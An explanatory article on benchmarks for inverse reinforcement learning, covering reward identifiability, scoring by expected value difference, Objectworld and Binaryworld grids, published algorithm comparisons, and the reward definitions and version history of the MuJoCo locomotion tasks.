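# Test environments for inverse reinforcement learning, from Objectworld to MuJoCo, D4RL and Atari

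## What must a test environment for inverse reinforcement learning supply?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL instead starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes two well-known uses: teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights and predicting the routes of taxi drivers.

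A researcher who infers a taxi driver's reward function from driving records cannot check the result, because the true function is unknown. Most comparisons of IRL algorithms therefore use simulated tasks, where the experimenter writes the reward function and hides it from the algorithm. Common tasks include small grids, simulated walking robots and Atari video games. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) found that methods are hard to compare meaningfully because researchers use so many environments and metrics, with so little standardisation.

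### The problem, in a corridor of five cells

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and γ makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

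In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. It starts in cell 3 and has two actions, east and west; pushing against an end wall leaves it where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins in cell 5, the goal. The task never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go east in every cell. The agent then reaches the goal after two steps and stays there, for a return of 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 8.1.

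Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with an MDP without its reward function and a set of demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an expert. The learner has to find a reward function that best explains the demonstrations. In the corridor, it would watch the agent go east twice and then push against the wall forever, and it would have to infer the agent's goal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first stated the problem formally. They gave algorithms for the case where the learner knows the expert's whole policy and for the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of trajectories.

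### A hidden reward, a demonstrator and a score

Any test of an IRL algorithm needs a task with a true reward that the learner cannot see, a demonstrator that pursues that reward, and a way to score the result. The demonstrator is usually synthetic. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) train an expert policy on the true reward by reinforcement learning and then hide the reward from the IRL algorithm. In a small MDP, the tester can instead compute the expert's policy by planning.

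An imperfect expert can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) draw many of their demonstrations from a noisy expert, who picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q is the total reward the expert can expect after that action. This expert often makes mistakes that lose little reward but rarely makes ones that lose a lot, so its choices show how much better the best action is, whereas a perfect expert's choices show only which action is best.

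A synthetic expert can follow exactly the model of behaviour that the algorithm assumes, but people do not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most IRL algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality, and that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. For example, people seem to discount the future hyperbolically, while the usual model has them discount it exponentially. A good score with a synthetic expert is therefore evidence about how well an algorithm infers rewards when its model of the expert is right, but much weaker evidence about how well it learns from people.

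### What the tester may hand the learner

Two algorithms that pass a test of "IRL" may have solved problems of very different difficulty, because testers differ in how much information they give the algorithm.

A test environment may give the learner the features of the reward. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to find the weights. In the corridor, the single feature "the agent is on the goal" already identifies the goal, so the learner has one weight to find, and only its sign affects the policy. Poor features can prevent the learner from succeeding. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) points out that the learner will fail to imitate the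 expert if no reward in the permitted class explains the expert well. Some tests make the choice of features part of the problem, as Objectworld does by mixing relevant features with distractors.

A learner that has transition probabilities can also calculate how likely any trajectory is under any candidate reward, including trajectories that nobody demonstrated. It can take into account that some movements are accidental, such as a step west caused by a slippery floor. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume known transition probabilities and known features. In their model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the chance that the dynamics allow it, multiplied by the exponential of its reward. They compute the gradients of this likelihood exactly and find a unique set of weights. Earlier published algorithms for the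 same model approximated this calculation, and the exact version learned better rewards in the paper's experiments.

A test environment also needs a planner, which finds the best policy for a given reward. A typical IRL algorithm guesses a reward, finds the best policy for it, compares that policy with the demonstrations and adjusts the guess. In a small MDP with known transitions, a method such as value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states reachable from it, can find the best policy to any desired accuracy. In a large task the learner must run reinforcement learning inside the loop instead, which Ho and Ermon give as the reason many IRL algorithms require an extremely large amount of computation. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that when a policy trained on a learned reward does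 badly, the reward may be fine and the training at fault. An exact planner rules out that explanation, which makes the scores easier to interpret.

For a simulated robot or a video game, the tester usually cannot provide a table of transition probabilities but can let the learner act in the simulator. The learner tries a policy, sees where it ends up and compares its own trajectories with the expert's. It has to estimate the dynamics from samples, but it gets much more information than a fixed recording of the expert would give, because a recording contains no data on states the expert avoided. A tester can also let the learner choose the conditions under which the expert demonstrates. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics for each round of demonstrations. Their method needed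 up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward, though it also assumes known features and, in its main analysis, a known level of noise in the expert.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Even with all of this and unlimited demonstrations from an optimal expert, the learner cannot uniquely determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the expert does. Nonzero rewards are ambiguous too, because multiplying a reward by a positive number scales every return by the same factor and leaves the same policies optimal. Adding a constant to the reward at every step of a never-ending task also leaves them optimal.

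Reward shaping is a larger source of ambiguity. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the added terms are discounted and summed along a trajectory, the γΦ(s′) of each step cancels the −Φ(s) of the next, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. With γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, the first term goes to zero as T grows, and −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent started. In the corridor, let the potential of each cell be its number. An agent that goes east from cell 3 receives an extra 0.6, then 0.5, then −0.5 for every step at the east wall. An agent that goes west receives −1.2, then −1.1, then −0.1 for every step at the west wall. Both discounted sums are −3, so the shaped reward ranks the two trajectories as the original did, although it now rewards or penalizes individual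 steps that had zero reward in the original.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any change other than shaping and positive linear rescaling can alter it in some MDP. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward is a form of shaping, because a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds exactly c to each step. Where episodes can end, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be zero in terminal states, and an added constant generally breaks that rule. For example, an extra +1 per step can give an agent a reason to delay the end of the episode.

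The ambiguity is wider within one fixed MDP. Skalse and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy that reveals every optimal action in every state determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal in that MDP. For example, a "direction reward" for the corridor could give +1 for each step east, −1 for each step west and 0 for pushing against a wall. No combination of scaling and shaping turns the goal reward into this one, yet the best policy under both is to go east in every cell.

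Another result of Skalse and colleagues shows that if the expert is noisy and the learner knows how noisy, the expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping and changes that preserve the expected reward of each action in each state. The policy also determines the reward's scale, because an expert with more at stake makes fewer mistakes, and with enough data the learner could rule out the direction reward. Villin and colleagues cite recent results that demonstrations in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can also resolve the ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) covers methods that instead normalise the reward in each state by convention, for instance by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action. This selects one reward from the family, which is the true one only if the true reward obeys the convention.

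### Scoring a learned reward

What a test environment must supply depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong reward is acceptable if the goal is only to imitate the expert and the reward helps with that, but not if the goal is to learn the expert's preferences.

The score must penalise harmful differences between the learned and true rewards, but not harmless ones. Arora and Doshi note that subtracting one reward from the other penalises harmless rescaling. It can also miss harmful differences, because two rewards that differ in only a few states can still produce very different behaviour. Counting the states where the learned policy picks the expert's action has a similar flaw, since one wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task but barely change the count. They conclude that the tester should compare the values of the learned and expert policies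 under the true reward.

Levine and colleagues call their version of this the expected value difference (EVD). They find the optimal policy for the learned reward, measure its expected return under the true reward, and subtract that from the return of the best policy:

The expected value difference (EVD) is the true return of the policy that is best under the true reward, minus the true return of the policy that is best under the learned reward.

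Suppose one algorithm has learned the goal reward in the corridor and another has learned the direction reward. The agent goes east under either reward, so both policies earn 8.1 and both algorithms get an EVD of 0, which is a perfect score.

Suppose the goal moves to cell 1 and the agent plans again with each learned reward. The goal reward depends on the goal and not on the cell number, so the agent goes west, for a return of 8.1 and an EVD of 0. The shaped version from above would also have an EVD of 0, since its extra terms still sum to −3 on every trajectory. With the direction reward, the agent goes east to an empty cell and earns nothing, so the EVD is 8.1, the worst possible in this corridor. Levine and colleagues score each learned reward both in the environment where the algorithm learned it and in new random ones. They expect a reward built on the wrong features to do badly in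 the new environments even if it did well in the original.

Gleave and colleagues also use an example with three outcomes to show that an agent can pass a test with the wrong reward function. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that the user prefers A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly in every test where it can reach A. When it can't, it chooses C, the outcome the user likes least. Their proposed method, EPIC, compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy. It removes the shaping from both and uses the correlation between what remains to measure the distance between them.

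Two methods that return no usable reward serve as the standard baselines. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict which action the expert takes in each state. It is simple, but Ho and Ermon note that it tends to need a lot of data, because small errors lead the agent into states the expert never showed, where the errors compound. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced, trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the expert's. Fu and colleagues point out that the discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because, at the optimum, it outputs 0.5 for every state and action.

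Either method could learn "go east" in the original corridor and match the expert's return of 8.1, but neither would give the tester a reward to plan with after the goal moved. If an IRL algorithm only matches these methods in the environment where it was trained, its score shows that it can imitate but is little evidence that it found the right reward.

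## What do gridworlds and Objectworld show about a learned reward?

Small grids allow exact planning, so a bad score points to a problem with the learned reward rather than the planner. Researchers have used such grids since the first work on IRL, but the early ones were easy because a learner could do well by finding the goal or going where the expert went. Objectworld, which Levine and colleagues built in 2011, has a reward that is harder to learn, and researchers still use it to check whether a learner has found the correct reward.

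### The first grids

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* covered two kinds of reward: a table with one number per state, and a weighted sum of features for state spaces too large for a table. Its first experiment used a 5×5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left cell and heads for the upper-right one, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The learner knows the dynamics and the expert's policy, and has to find the reward for each of the 25 cells. Shaz-5 later re-implemented this experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and obtained a reward close to the true one. But the table only gives rewards for the cells of one particular grid, so a tester cannot try it on another.

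Abbeel and Ng used a much larger grid, 128×128, divided into 64 "macrocells" of 16×16 cells. They gave the learner one feature per macrocell, equal to 1 inside it and 0 outside. Each macrocell had a 10% chance of a positive reward of random size, so a typical grid had about six rewarded macrocells.

Their algorithm works with feature expectations, which here are the expected discounted time that an agent spends in each macrocell:

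μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

where φ(s) is the list of features of state s. The reward is w·φ(s) for some unknown weights w, so the expected return of a policy π is w·μ(π). Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then for any weights of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The learner therefore earns nearly as much reward as the expert under the true weights, even if it hasn't identified those weights. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward. They scored the learned policy by its value as a fraction of the expert's, which doesn't test whether the algorithm recovered the true reward.

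One of Abbeel and Ng's baselines repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and acted at random everywhere else. According to a summary on the blog Hacklines, IRL needed about 100 times fewer trajectories than this baseline. Much of that gap probably comes from the size of the grid, since the baseline has to learn what to do in each of 16,384 cells separately, while the IRL learner has 64 features. Abbeel and Ng also built a driving simulator, a three-lane road seen from above, in which their method learned several driving styles, such as keeping to the right lane while avoiding collisions.

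Grids with random rewards became a common test. In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) found that these grids have too little structure to evaluate algorithms, because a learner can do well just by locating the goal. They designed two grids with more structure. In one, the best corner lies at the end of a narrow passage beside a pit. In the other, only the goal and a few paths leading to it give any reward.

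The extra structure helped less than one might expect. In the narrow passage, all three algorithms that Ratia and colleagues compared earned more than 0.95, compared with 0.9964 for the expert, and on the path grid they came very close to the expert. The algorithms differed widely only when they used a crude one-step approximation of their gradients. In that case, the one that matches feature expectations found no sensible policy.

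A third task in the same paper showed clearer differences between the algorithms. A sailing boat has to reach a goal quickly in a changing wind, and the true reward puts a weight of −100,000 on sailing straight into the wind, while the other five weights lie between −1 and −4. Two learners each chose the expert's action in 93.91% of states. One earned −11.76, the same as the expert, and the other earned −416.44. Ratia and colleagues traced most such losses to a small number of wrong actions against the wind.

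### How Objectworld is built

An Objectworld map is an N×N grid, usually 32×32, with coloured objects placed at random. Each object has an inner and an outer colour, both drawn from the same set of C colours. The agent can step in four directions or stay where it is, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different, random direction.

Only two of the outer colours affect the reward. Call them red and blue. In the usual version, the true reward of a cell is

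- +1 if it lies within 3 cells of an object with a red outer colour and within 2 cells of one with a blue outer colour,
- −1 if it lies within 3 cells of red but not within 2 cells of blue,
- 0 everywhere else.

The other outer colours and all the inner colours are distractors. A cell near a blue object but no red one has zero reward, and a cell near a red object has negative reward unless a blue one is also nearby.

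With C colours, the learner gets 2C features for each cell: the Euclidean distances to the nearest object of each inner colour and of each outer colour. Two of the four features are irrelevant with two colours, and 22 of the 24 with twelve. Levine and colleagues also made a discrete version for an N×N map that replaces each distance with N binary features, which record whether the distance is less than 1, less than 2, and so on up to N. Each cell of a 32×32 map then has 128 features with two colours and 768 with twelve.

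The demonstrations are paths of length 8. Sixteen of them visit at most 128 of the 1,024 cells, so the learner has to work out the reward of most cells from others with similar features.

Levine and colleagues scored each learned reward by its EVD, the true return lost by planning with it, on the training map and on four new maps. The new maps had the same size and number of colours but freshly placed objects. The learner sees no demonstrations on the new maps. It computes each cell's reward from that cell's features, and the planner finds the best policy for those rewards. The researchers repeated the procedure with eight random environments.

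### Why no linear reward fits

Let x₁ be 1 in cells within 3 of red and 0 elsewhere, and let x₂ be 1 in cells within 2 of blue and 0 elsewhere. The true reward is then

r = −x₁ + 2x₁x₂.

A linear learner can only choose the coefficients in w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A cell near both colours must have a higher reward than a cell near blue alone, so w₁ must be positive. But a cell near red alone must have a lower reward than a cell near neither, so w₁ must also be negative. A linear reward therefore can't even put the four kinds of cell in the right order.

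If all four kinds count equally, the linear reward with the smallest squared error is −0.5 + x₂:

| Near red (x₁) | Near blue (x₂) | True reward | Closest linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −0.5 |
| yes | no | −1 | −0.5 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | +1 | 0.5 |

This reward ignores red altogether and sends the agent to any blue object. (An actual learner fits behaviour and not a table of rewards, so its weights will differ, but it runs into the same contradiction.)

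The discrete features do not help a linear learner. With a threshold at every distance, it can fit any function of the distance to red and any function of the distance to blue, but it can only add the two, so moving closer to red changes the reward by the same amount whether or not blue is nearby. Raw distances are worse, because the reward must then rise or fall at a constant rate with each distance and cannot jump at three cells.

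A wrong reward of this kind may go undetected on a single map. If every blue object happens to lie beside a red one, "go to blue" works almost as well as the true reward. It fails on a new map where some blue objects stand alone, and testing on the four fresh maps is meant to reveal such errors.

### Results on the grid and on the highway

Levine and colleagues introduced Objectworld together with a learner that can represent such rewards, Gaussian process IRL (GPIRL). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which inputs that lie close together tend to have similar outputs. In GPIRL, the input is a cell's list of features and the output is its reward. A kernel determines how closely the rewards of two cells with features x and x′ are related:

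k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²).

Here β sets the overall scale, and λₖ is the relevance of feature k. The learner fits the relevances along with the rewards, so it can discard a distractor by reducing its λₖ to zero. It starts with trial rewards at a set of reference points, uses the kernel to interpolate to every other cell, and computes the policy a noisy expert would follow under those rewards. It then adjusts the trial rewards and the kernel to make the demonstrations more likely, with a penalty for complexity. On a new map, the same interpolation assigns a reward to each cell.

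The main comparisons were with maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt) and FIRL, an earlier method by Levine and colleagues. MaxEnt assumes a noisy expert, as GPIRL does, but a linear reward. FIRL builds new features out of the given ones but assumes an expert who makes no mistakes. With 16 or more examples on 32×32 maps, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. With 32 examples, it still did so as the number of colours rose to twelve. MaxEnt and FIRL improved with more examples but still performed worse than GPIRL, and MaxEnt did worse with raw distances than with discrete features.

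GPIRL and MaxEnt share a model of the expert, so the difference in their results is good evidence about the form of the reward. The difference between GPIRL and FIRL is harder to interpret because FIRL also models the expert differently. Levine and colleagues think the noisy demonstrations probably caused FIRL's poor results. In one example, FIRL learned an overly complicated reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal.

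The second test was a highway simulator modelled on earlier driving tasks such as Abbeel and Ng's. The agent drives on a three-lane road at up to four times the constant speed of the other traffic. The other vehicles are cars or motorcycles, each either civilian or police. The features are the agent's speed, its lane, and its distance to the nearest vehicle of each type, ahead and behind, in each lane. The true reward favours driving as fast as possible, but no faster than double the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. Like Objectworld's reward, this one depends on a combination of features, because high speed and nearby police are bad only together.

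On the training highways with discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the earlier methods, but on new highways it was much better. Testing only on the training highways would have made the three methods look similar. Levine and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward for the training highways but had not expressed it in terms of the right features.

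### Binaryworld

GPIRL relies on cells with similar features having similar rewards, which is true in most of Objectworld. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* that its rewards form separate clusters when cells are plotted by their distances to the two relevant colours. Within a cluster, neighbours have the same reward.

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) designed a grid where the assumption fails. In Binaryworld, every cell is randomly blue or red, and a cell's features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3×3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Of the 512 possible blocks, 126 have a positive reward, 126 a negative one, and 260 a reward of zero. Changing a single cell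 from red to blue can turn a positive reward negative, yet two blocks with four blue cells each have the same reward even if they differ in eight of their nine cells.

A linear reward fails here for much the same reason as in Objectworld. Turning a given cell blue always changes a linear reward by the same amount, but the true reward goes up when the number of blue cells rises from three to four and down when it rises from four to five.

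Wulfmeier and colleagues used the task to test DeepIRL, which replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network that takes a cell's features and outputs its reward. In each round of training, the network assigns a reward to every cell, a planner computes the noisy expert's policy for those rewards, and the learner calculates how often that policy would visit each cell. The network then raises the reward of cells the real expert visited more often than that and lowers the reward of cells the expert visited less often.

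On Binaryworld, DeepIRL recovered the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations. GPIRL's rewards were correct for some of the blocks in the demonstrations but wrong for blocks that weren't in them, and they were too smooth. GPIRL would need many more demonstrations to cover all 512 combinations. On Objectworld, GPIRL found a good reward from few demonstrations, while DeepIRL needed more to catch up and overfitted slightly more as the number of distractors grew. Neither learner is better in general, because GPIRL's Gaussian process has a built-in assumption that reduces the number of demonstrations needed when it is true and increases it otherwise.

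Jin and colleagues tried to keep the data efficiency without the assumption. Their method stacks two Gaussian processes. The first maps the given features to new coordinates, and the second maps those coordinates to rewards, so blocks with the same reward can end up close together even if their original features are far apart. Both GPIRL and the stacked version performed satisfactorily on the Binaryworld maps they were trained on, but the stacked version did significantly better on new maps.

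### Where the design favours the learner

The demonstrations in the 2011 experiments came from the same noisy policy that GPIRL and MaxEnt assume, so a good score may partly reflect a correct assumption about the expert. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead used an expert that followed the optimal policy but took 30% of its actions at random. GPIRL still learned a good Objectworld reward from few examples, so its success doesn't depend on the expert exactly matching its assumptions.

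The model of the expert does matter, though. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the 2011 settings and code and changed only this model. They let the amount of noise in the expert's behavior vary from state to state, where the standard model keeps it constant, and their algorithm learns how the noise depends on the features. Their linear method beat GPIRL with discrete features and fewer than 32 examples, but the Gaussian process methods were far ahead with raw distances and eight or more examples.

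A linear method performed best on this task, which is odd because no linear function can express the task's reward. The flexible methods may have had too few examples to use their flexibility. Also, Bui and colleagues computed policies on new maps from both the learned reward and the learned noise levels, so a low EVD there isn't evidence about the reward alone.

Levine and colleagues tested their model of the expert more directly by checking how well the methods learned the police rule on the highway from human driving. The people drove imperfectly, but GPIRL reflected the intended policy more accurately than the earlier methods did, and about as well as it had with synthetic demonstrations. They take this as a sign that the noise model describes human error reasonably well. They also published a video of the human driving next to an optimal driver, whose demonstration the learners never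 received.

This evidence is useful but limited. The experimenters could score the result because they had chosen the rule the drivers were following. The test covers slips in carrying out a known goal, but not people who pursue their own goals or plan badly in some systematic way.

The features also help the learner. The tester computes the true reward from the distances to red and blue objects and gives the learner those same distances, plus distractors. The learner has to find out which distances matter and how they combine, but it doesn't have to discover that distance to an object is the right thing to measure. In one experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a five-layer network only the location of each object, so it had to learn the spatial relations itself. It needed more demonstrations to approach the performance of the network with ready-made features. They note that it could not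 have outperformed that network, because the ready-made features are optimal for these tasks.

GPIRL had a further advantage in the tests with raw distances. Levine and colleagues gave it a modified kernel that stretches part of each distance scale and compresses the rest. This kernel suits a reward like Objectworld's, which has wide flat regions with sudden steps between them.

The GPIRL paper acknowledges that its tasks were chosen to be hard for linear methods. It says MaxEnt should do about as well as GPIRL if the features already form a good basis for a linear reward. In Objectworld, adding the product x₁x₂ to the features would be enough, because the reward −x₁ + 2x₁x₂ is linear in x₁ and x₁x₂. The paper argues that one can rarely be sure of having such features in practice, and that earlier work also suggests nonlinear methods often do better. The human driving data is not evidence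 either way, because the police rule is nonlinear too.

The results suggest that when the reward depends on a combination of features and nobody has supplied that combination, GPIRL finds it from little data and a linear method does not. They don't show how often real rewards are like this, because experimenters choose the reward in these grids.

### What an EVD number means

EVDs from different Objectworld papers aren't directly comparable, because the papers may use different versions of the environment. In the version Jin and colleagues describe, for example, a state has positive reward only if it is within 1 step of a red object and 3 steps of a blue one. They found that GPIRL's rewards were still noisy after 64 demonstrations, whereas in the 2011 experiments GPIRL matched the true reward from 16.

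*Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, 2019) used a 10×10 map with 25 objects and 20 short demonstrations. Ju's method, which has a linear and a neural-network version, learns a probability distribution over rewards. The EVDs were 48.9 for MaxEnt, 31.1 for a neural-network MaxEnt, 33.7 for Ju's linear version and 11.3 for the neural one. With rewards between −1 and 1 and Ju's discount factor of 0.9, every return lies between −10 and 10, so the EVD as usually defined cannot exceed 20. The published figures must be on another scale, perhaps a sum over starting cells. A reader can use them to rank the four methods but not to compare them with results from other papers.

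Ju also drew several rewards from the learned distribution, requiring that their weights differ by at least a set amount and that each have a low EVD. The resulting reward maps had visibly different patterns, but their EVDs were all around 10.2. Some of the differences may be harmless, such as shaping or a change of scale. Others may be real errors that don't raise EVD on this map, so measuring EVD on one map isn't enough to distinguish them from the harmless differences.

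Ju used Objectworld and left out the usual physics-based control tasks because grids are almost the only available environments where a researcher can draw the learned reward as a heat map beside the true one. This kind of inspection is much harder with a simulated robot whose state has dozens of dimensions.

### Hyperbolic rewards in 2026

Objectworld is still in use. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it as their only test with a known reward. Their learner picks a target point θ in the space of features and makes a cell's reward fall with its distance d from the target:

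R(s) = −½d².

In the simpler version, d is ordinary Euclidean distance. The reward is then a sum of separate terms, −½(φₖ − θₖ)² for each feature k, so the argument against linear rewards applies to it as well: the effect of being near red cannot depend on blue. In the other version, d is distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with radius. With curvature −1 the formula is

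d = arcosh(θ₀φ₀ − θ·φ), where φ₀ = √(1 + ‖φ‖²) and θ₀ = √(1 + ‖θ‖²).

Because φ₀ mixes all the features together, the effect of one can now depend on another. Take only the distances to red and blue, and set the target at θ = (1, 1). A cell at distance 0 from both colours gets a reward of −0.7. A cell ten steps from both gets −2.4, and a cell at distance 0 from red but ten from blue gets −3.6. The true rewards of these cells are +1, 0 and −1, so the order is right, with only two parameters. (A cell near blue alone also gets −3.6, when it should rank with the second cell, so the fit is imperfect.)

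Rusu and colleagues compared two hyperbolic versions with the Euclidean one, linear MaxEnt and DeepIRL, on 32×32 maps with 50 objects and on four new maps each time. Both hyperbolic versions had lower EVDs than the other three methods, and the more strongly curved one did best as the number of examples grew. Both also outperformed the other methods as the number of objects rose from 8 to 50.

Two things weaken the comparison. First, it omits GPIRL, which did well on this task with few demonstrations in 2011. Of the baselines it includes, DeepIRL is known to need more data on Objectworld, and the other two cannot express the reward. Second, Objectworld's features are distances, and its best cells are those where two of these distances are small. A learner that rewards closeness to a target point in a space of distances may fit this benchmark better than it would fit a task with other kinds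 of features.

Their second test used camera recordings of real visitors moving among 13 exhibits in a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. Nobody knows the visitors' true reward, so Rusu and colleagues measured how far simulated paths strayed from the recorded ones. The more strongly curved version came closest, with 15 parameters against 1,601 for DeepIRL. But 13 of the 15 features were again distances, this time to the exhibits, and the test set contained only four visitors.

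To check the reward itself, they also measured how strongly the learned reward depends on being near both exhibits in a pair at once, and compared this with how much visitors who approached one exhibit also tended to approach the other. The correlation was 0.52 for the best hyperbolic version, 0.21 for DeepIRL, and close to zero for the linear and Euclidean rewards. The linear and Euclidean rewards add up separate terms, so they have no such dependence to measure and could not have done better. Only the comparison with DeepIRL is informative, and it is based on 26 recorded walks.

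## How are the MuJoCo locomotion tests built, and why do most methods now pass them?

Objectworld combines simple movements with a complicated reward. In the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, the reward is little more than forward speed, but the learner has to control a jointed body without knowing the physics that moves it. Researchers have used these tasks as a standard test of imitation and IRL methods since 2016. The best methods now earn about as much reward as the expert, although results still depend on the number of demonstrations and on how carefully researchers tune each method.

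### Five bodies and their rewards

MuJoCo is a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move when forces act on them and they touch the ground. The locomotion tasks first appeared in 2016 in OpenAI Gym, a library of environments for reinforcement learning. The Farama Foundation now maintains them in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Gymnasium gives its environments a common interface, so researchers can easily run one algorithm on many tasks (*Gymnasium*, 2024).

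Hopper is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. In every step, which lasts 0.008 seconds, the agent applies a torque between −1 and 1 to each of three joints. It sees eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page gives the true reward as

r = 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖².

Here v is the torso's forward speed during the step, in metres per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques. The constant 1 is a survival bonus for every step in which the hopper stays upright. An episode lasts 1,000 steps (eight seconds) but ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

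The control cost is only 0.003 per step with all three torques at their maximum, so the hopper is rewarded almost entirely for staying up and moving forward. A hopper that balances on the spot for the full eight seconds earns a total reward of about 1,000.

Walker2d is a two-dimensional figure with two legs, and the Farama Foundation lists the same three weights for it. HalfCheetah is also two-dimensional and two-legged, but it has no survival bonus. Its reward is v − 0.1‖a‖², according to the Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* page. A fall doesn't end the episode, which ends only at the 1,000-step limit, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page.

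Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page lists a reward made up of a survival bonus of 1 and forward speed with a weight of 1, minus a control cost of 0.5‖a‖² over eight torques and a small penalty for hard contact. The control cost matters much more here than in Hopper. With random torques it averages 1.33 per step, which is more than the survival bonus, so an ant that moves its legs at random without advancing gets a negative return.

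Humanoid has two legs and two arms, and the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists 17 torques and 348 observed numbers. The foundation's *mo humanoid* page gives forward speed a weight of 1.25 and the control cost a weight of 0.1. The documentation of torchwm, a third-party library, lists a survival bonus of 5 per step. This bonus dominates the reward, since a humanoid would have to run at four metres per second to earn as much from its speed.

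In all five tasks the learner sees the body's forward speed, though by default not how far it has travelled. A very simple function of the learner's inputs therefore approximates the true reward well. In Hopper that function is 1 plus the forward speed, which is one of the eleven inputs, so the main difficulty is learning to move.

### One name for several tasks

The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes the history of the tasks, which have gone through six versions, numbered 0 to 5. All six use body models from about 2012, which the foundation calls unrealistic compared with actual robots. Version 5 corrected several errors that could affect scores. Before then, Walker2d's left foot had about twice the friction of its right foot, bodies received the survival bonus even for the step in which they fell, and Humanoid's contact cost was always zero.

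Users also reported on GitHub, in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, that Ant's contact forces became zero when they upgraded to MuJoCo 2.0, so the reward depended on which MuJoCo release a researcher had installed. Version 4 leaves contact forces out by default, and version 5 restores them to both the reward and the observations. This changes the reward only slightly, because the contact cost can't exceed 0.039 per step, but it may affect the learner more, since the learner now has 105 inputs instead of 27.

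The algorithm used to train the expert makes even more difference. The HalfCheetah expert in the AIRL experiments had a return of 1,811, while one in a 2025 comparison had a return of 12,266. A learner's return is therefore hard to interpret without the return of the expert it copied.

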